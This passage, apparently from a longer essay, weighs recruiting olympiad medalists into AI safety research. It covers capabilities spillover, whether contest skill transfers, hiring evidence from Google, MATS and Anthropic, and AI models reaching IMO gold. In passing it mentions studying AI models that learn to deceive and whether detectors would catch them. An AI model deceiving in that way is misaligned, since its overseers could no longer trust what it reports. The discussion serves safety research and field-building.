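The best-known medalist to go into AI safety is Paul Christiano, who won IMO silver and helped found SPARC. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. He had won IMO gold for Canada in 2003 and 2004, the second time with a perfect score, according to 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026). Before the announcement, he had written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone. He wants to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to study AI systems,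 according to Cohen's *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (2026).

Tsimerman's move shows that a medalist can become interested in alignment, but it is weak evidence for recruiting teenagers because he moved 22 years after his last olympiad, when he already had a research career.

### The risk of supplying capabilities research

A recruiter who gets medalists interested in AI can't control which part of it they choose. Suppose a camp draws three students into AI who would otherwise have become pure mathematicians or traders at firms like Jane Street. One joins an alignment team, and the other two work on making models more capable. If faster progress makes AI more dangerous, the camp has helped only if the alignment researcher reduces the danger by more than the other two add to it.

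Recruiters seek out medalists because they think exceptional people are hard to replace in alignment, and such people are presumably hard to replace in capabilities research as well. People who run camps could argue that a single capabilities recruit changes little because the company would otherwise hire someone else. That may be true of most jobs, but it seems less likely to be true when the recruit is a medalist.

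A better answer is that many of these students would have gone into AI anyway. This was less likely in 2013, when few teenagers thought of advanced AI as a career, than it is in 2026, when companies offer medalists more than half a million dollars a year to build it. The risk was therefore probably greatest for the early camps, though SPARC's founders didn't object to alumni joining companies like Google.

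People worried about AI disagree about whether to work at companies that develop it. Nichols (2026) reports in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* that Tsimerman thinks such a company is the best place to work on safety. A researcher there works close to the most advanced models and the people who train them. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement, whose donors paid for much of the olympiad recruitment, has grown too close to the AI companies. If Williams is right, students who meet the field through the movement's camps will tend to see a job at an AI company as the natural next step, and some will take jobs in capabilities research.

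The risk also depends on the form of recruitment. A machine learning class for thirty teenagers gives all of them skills that any AI company can use, whether or not they choose to work on safety. Helping an adult medalist who already wants to work on alignment find a job in the field is much less risky, though that person may change teams later.

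## Whether contest skill carries over to alignment research, and whether selecting for it narrows the field

Nobody seems to have compared medalists' alignment research with other people's, so the argument over whether contest skill carries over depends on evidence from nearby fields and the experience of people who hire researchers.

### The case for carry-over

People who learn fast and reason well tend to do well in any technical subject. These abilities may matter especially in alignment, where specific knowledge goes out of date quickly. In late 2025, teams at some leading AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Recruiters can't know what skills the work will require in 2030, so they might reasonably choose people who learn new ones easily.

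The best evidence comes from mathematics. Contestants with higher IMO scores go on to publish more papers, even compared with others who earned doctorates at the same university. An IMO problem takes a few hours at most and a research problem can take years, so contest skill predicts success on much longer problems. But mathematicians mostly work on precisely stated questions, and colleagues can check their proofs. There is little evidence that contest skill predicts success in work with neither precise questions nor checkable results. IMO contestants have won few science prizes outside mathematics, though few of them may have tried another field.

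### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose novel the book programs gave away, doubts that proven talent carries over to alignment research. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he writes that funders "cannot just pay $5 million apiece to a bunch of legible geniuses" and expect great work. By "legible" he means that outsiders can easily recognize their achievements.

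He gives three reasons. People who proved themselves in fields with quick, clear feedback may do less well without it. They chose a field where others would notice their talent, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. They probably lack whatever trait makes someone good at alignment, because the trait is rare.

The point about feedback is the most serious for olympiads. An IOI contestant sees a score during the contest and can try again, while someone studying deception in AI models may never find out whether a method would have worked on a real case. The point about choosing a field applies better to a professor than to a fifteen-year-old, who gives up no other career by entering a contest. The trait's rarity among medalists is not by itself a reason to look elsewhere. If one person in a million has it but one medalist in a thousand does, medalists are still a very good place to look.

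Yudkowsky also argues that neither the geniuses nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. The experiment by Baig and colleagues partly supports this claim, because experienced researchers agreed fairly well only on the clearer cases, and only after discussing their differences.

Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading, are more likely to make core contributions than a random person. He would have a little more hope if funders separated promising large rewards to anyone who produces good work from paying people in advance because they might produce some later. He also has little hope for anyone who waited for somebody else to explain the danger. Camps and free books explain it to people, so on this view they mostly find the wrong ones. But his test of a core researcher is the ability to write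 his list unprompted, and he says that apparently nobody else did, so the test is of little use to recruiters.

### What Terence Tao might lack

Terence Tao won IMO gold at 13 and later a Fields Medal, which makes him a hard case for anyone who doubts that mathematical talent carries over to alignment research. *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a 20-year-old Tao who was trustworthy, eager to work on alignment and mentored by Yudkowsky would make far more progress than anyone has so far.

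The questioner assumes that alignment is very difficult and divides intelligence into two parts. The first is roughly what IQ tests measure, such as memory, speed and pattern recognition, and it helps people come up with ideas. The second, "consistency of world model", helps people reject bad ideas, and includes noticing small contradictions in one's own beliefs and identifying the key point in a problem. The questioner puts Tao near the human limit on the first and Einstein near it on the second, but suspects that people with very high IQs who lack the second could learn much of it.

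Someone who replied thought the missing quality might depend more on personality or culture than on intelligence. On this account, brilliant people work on the wrong problem because they never think of applying their intelligence to choosing a better one. That would be good news for the camps, which can at least get students to think about which problem to work on.

In a separate discussion about offering leading mathematicians money to work on alignment, one participant argued that alignment research is close to existing mathematics and theoretical computer science. This person added that the most famous mathematicians made their names by opening up new areas of thought, and that the best may be a thousand times as productive as an average researcher. The participant thought it would be absurd for such a young field to try out Terence Tao and decide he didn't fit.

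An opponent answered that English professors could tell whether Tao had a talent for writing, however far he surpassed them in mathematics. The opponent didn't object to offering the money, but thought people overestimated the correlation between mathematical and alignment ability. Each trial would also take experienced researchers' time, and someone who had spent a whole career on pure mathematics was unlikely to change direction.

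The argument about new areas is a good reason to recruit great mathematicians, but it doesn't extend to medalists, because olympiad contestants work on problems someone else chose. Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI is the closest thing to a real test, and it began only in July 2026.

### A reason to look closer

Many people in these arguments take a middle position. In a discussion of how effective altruists judge researchers, one participant had recently heard someone say that getting better technical research was easy, because "we just have to recruit the IMO winners". The participant replied that good research requires intelligence above some level, but also other things. A medal is enough to show that intelligence, though most intelligent people never compete for one.

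Another participant had seen many smart people fail to do useful research. They called the computer scientist Scott Aaronson famously brilliant, but wouldn't be optimistic about his alignment ideas without knowing more about them.

Medalists disagree about this. One in that discussion thought a medal showed some kind of intelligence and perhaps an ability to do mathematical research, but doubted that much of it transferred to other research. The two IMO medalists who commented on Samin's Russian books also disagreed about whether medalists were worth recruiting.

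Some arithmetic shows how both could be partly right. If contest skill and alignment ability each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them (a guess, since nobody has measured it), then a contestant who is one in 32,000 at contests has about a 1 percent chance of being that good at alignment. This is roughly 330 times a random person's chance. *Why the tails come apart* explains that when other things also matter to an outcome, the people who are best on one measure are seldom the best on a related one. Likewise, someone who is one in 32,000 at alignment has only about a 1 percent chance of being that good at contests, so a recruiter who looked only at contests would miss nearly all of the people who are best at alignment.

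Evan Chen, the SPARC alumnus, objects to judging contests by how well medalists do in research. Nobody thinks less of a table tennis champion for being ordinary at tennis, he argues, but people do belittle medalists who don't become researchers, partly because the word "math" covers both activities. He thinks olympiads are worthwhile for the friends, the hard work and the problem-solving skills that students can use elsewhere. This is a good defense of olympiads, but it doesn't help recruiters, who still need some way to predict research ability. Chen also suspects that some medalists drift into mathematical research because of the shared name. The same could happen in alignment if recruiters tell students that it is a branch of mathematics.

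### Contest winners at Google

Technology companies have hired contest winners for much longer than alignment groups have. *Berkson's paradox* (2015) quotes Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, as saying that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job". Norvig suggested that winners were used to finding a quick solution and moving on.

The finding came from a statistical model that Google built in the mid-2000s to predict which employees would do well. Furrow (2017), in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, points out that the model recorded only whether someone had taken part in contests, so a world champion counted the same as someone who had lost a regional round. Furrow, who used to lead engineering for Google's own contest, also thinks the company gave contests too much weight in hiring. Google hired him as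 an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, a good contest result and no experience.

Hiring people partly for their contest results can make contest winners look like worse workers even when contest skill does no harm. *Berkson's paradox* gives the example of a university that scores each applicant out of 100 for contests and out of 100 for job performance, and admits everyone whose total is at least 150. If the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread among applicants, students admitted with 60 for contests average 95 for job performance, because they needed at least 90 to get in. Students admitted with 100 for contests needed only 50, so they average 75.

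*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) simulates a more realistic case, in which contest skill and job performance are positively correlated in the population. The correlation stays positive among people hired by a perfect employer, but turns negative if the employer gives contests too much weight.

Norvig later said that the correlation had appeared in a small early data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data. His original remark is therefore no reason to avoid contest winners or to seek them out. An alignment group should still be careful about judging medalists in general by the ones it has hired. If it accepts medalists on weaker evidence than it requires from other applicants, they will tend to disappoint, no matter how well medals predict research ability.

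### What safety teams look for

A 2024 MATS study by yams, Jones and colleagues used interviews with 31 senior people in AI safety to sort researchers into rough types. "Iterators" run many experiments quickly and learn from the results. "Connectors" link theory with experiment and open new lines of research. "Amplifiers" understand the research but are most useful as managers and communicators. Most organizations wanted Iterators, and few wanted a Connector without a strong record.

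Medalists look like promising Iterators, a type that yams and colleagues thought employers could identify partly by speed on timed coding tests. Connectors were much harder to identify. A few interviewees thought intelligence measures or coding scores would be enough, but the most widely accepted method was conversation with several experts, usually over weeks. Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medalist, is one of the study's examples of a Connector.

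When MATS Research interviewed another 23 people in late 2025, it found that research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Senior researchers had little time to supervise newcomers, so employers wanted people who could work independently. Employers trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a colleague's, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. This finding suits MATS, which runs a program that gives newcomers this kind of experience, but interviewees also said three-month projects were often too short to show who could work without close supervision.

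The Anthropic Fellows Program selects people by trial work of this kind. Fellows work on a safety project for four months with an Anthropic mentor and a computing budget of about $15,000 a month. They don't need a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over 65 percent have published work from the program, and over 35 percent of past fellows joined the company to work on safety. Baig and colleagues' experiment on research proposals came out of the program.

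The publication rate shows that most fellows can produce research with a mentor's help. It doesn't show that trial work identifies researchers better than medals do, because Anthropic gives no figures for medalists or rejected applicants. Trial work is also expensive, with computing alone costing $60,000 per fellow, while IMO results are free. A trial also requires someone who is ready to do research, whereas students can win medals years earlier. A program could use medals to help decide whom to try out, then use the trial to decide whom to hire. Some of the employers MATS interviewed wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people.

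### Whether recruiting medalists narrows the field

Some critics say that olympiad recruiting narrows the field by bringing in fewer kinds of people. A former SPARC student, replying to Chen, recalled that more than 80 percent of the camp came from olympiads and complained that such students isolate themselves. The student asked how they could talk about economic policy if they knew nobody who had to work during high school.

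People from other backgrounds find AI safety difficult to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, policy and operations, who called it the most complicated career change they had made. But olympiads probably didn't cause their difficulties. Contests can also widen a field that otherwise recruits from a few famous universities, since the IMO draws students from around the world. The effect on the field depends on the share of recruits who come from contests, which nobody seems to have published.

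A second worry is that olympiads don't test management, communication or knowledge of how governments work, all of which safety organizations need. In 2024, organizations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted "Amplifiers", people who are especially good at management and communication. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting them was the "low hanging fruit" of field-building, the work of increasing the number and quality of people in a field. The usual reply is that other industries already train plenty of managers and communicators, and that safety groups can often hire them even if they know little about AI. On this view, recruiters of teenagers can concentrate on technical talent.

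Every recruit also needs good character, which that reply doesn't cover. In *Are successes at the IMO a reliable and objective measure*, a comment from the 2012 discussion, an olympiad medalist advised the Singularity Institute to relax its mathematical standard if it also wanted trustworthy, committed people. If one person in 50 has the right character, a pool of 300 medalists contains six suitable candidates, and a pool ten times as large contains 60. Whether to relax the standard depends on how much the extra mathematical ability is worth.

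Medalists might also draw the field toward neat, formal problems. Yudkowsky complains in *AGI Ruin* that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. People who spent their teens on problems with exact answers may especially like such work. One critic on LessWrong argues that alignment isn't a mathematical problem that a new Einstein could solve alone, and that judging a serious proposal takes political science, law and cognitive science as well as computer science.

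The history suggests that an interest in formal problems mostly led to recruiting medalists, rather than the other way around. The Singularity Institute wanted medalists because it already thought alignment was a mathematical problem. Pressure to publish also pushes researchers toward tidy questions, whether or not they have medals. And some formal work may turn out to be what the field needs, as Tsimerman hopes. Still, a narrowing toward formal problems would be the hardest kind to notice, because colleagues who all prefer such problems would tend to agree that they are the important ones.

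### Recruiting after AI won gold

In July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that IMO graders had given its model 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. A year earlier, its systems needed experts to translate the problems into formal language and took two to three days of computation. The new model worked from the problems in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. OpenAI's model also reached gold level, though the company didn't officially enter, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

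In 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored the full 42 points, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven human contestants got a perfect score. Deedy Das, the investor who surveyed medalists' employers, gave the problems to four other AI models and said that all of them scored 42.

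In 2025, OpenAI's team told Sequoia Capital that a humbling gap remained between contest problems and real mathematical discoveries. By November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks proofs by computer, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

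One conclusion is that research taste remains scarce. If AI can solve a problem once somebody has stated it exactly, people are most useful for choosing the problem and deciding what the answer means. The employers MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. This weakens the case for recruiting medalists, because they are easiest to recommend as Iterators, and AI is taking over much of what Iterators do.

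The opposite conclusion is that strong mathematicians are the best people to direct AI systems and check their work. A mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, and OpenAI used former medalists to grade its 2025 proofs. MATS similarly heard that senior engineers got much more out of AI programming tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code.

But the engineers' advantage came from experience, which teenage medalists don't have yet. Computers can also check a formal proof without a medalist's help, but no program can check whether a detector trained on models trained to lie would catch one that had learned to deceive on its own. Mathematicians are well placed to direct AI where someone can state a safety question formally, as Tsimerman wants to do, but on other questions they need the same research taste as everyone else.

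Students still take the IMO without AI, so a medal is as good a sign of quick learning as it was in 2012. But recruiters can now get much of medalists' skill at solving stated problems from a model. This weakens the case for recruiting medalists as problem solvers more than the case for recruiting them as fast learners who can develop research taste, provided they still have time to develop it.
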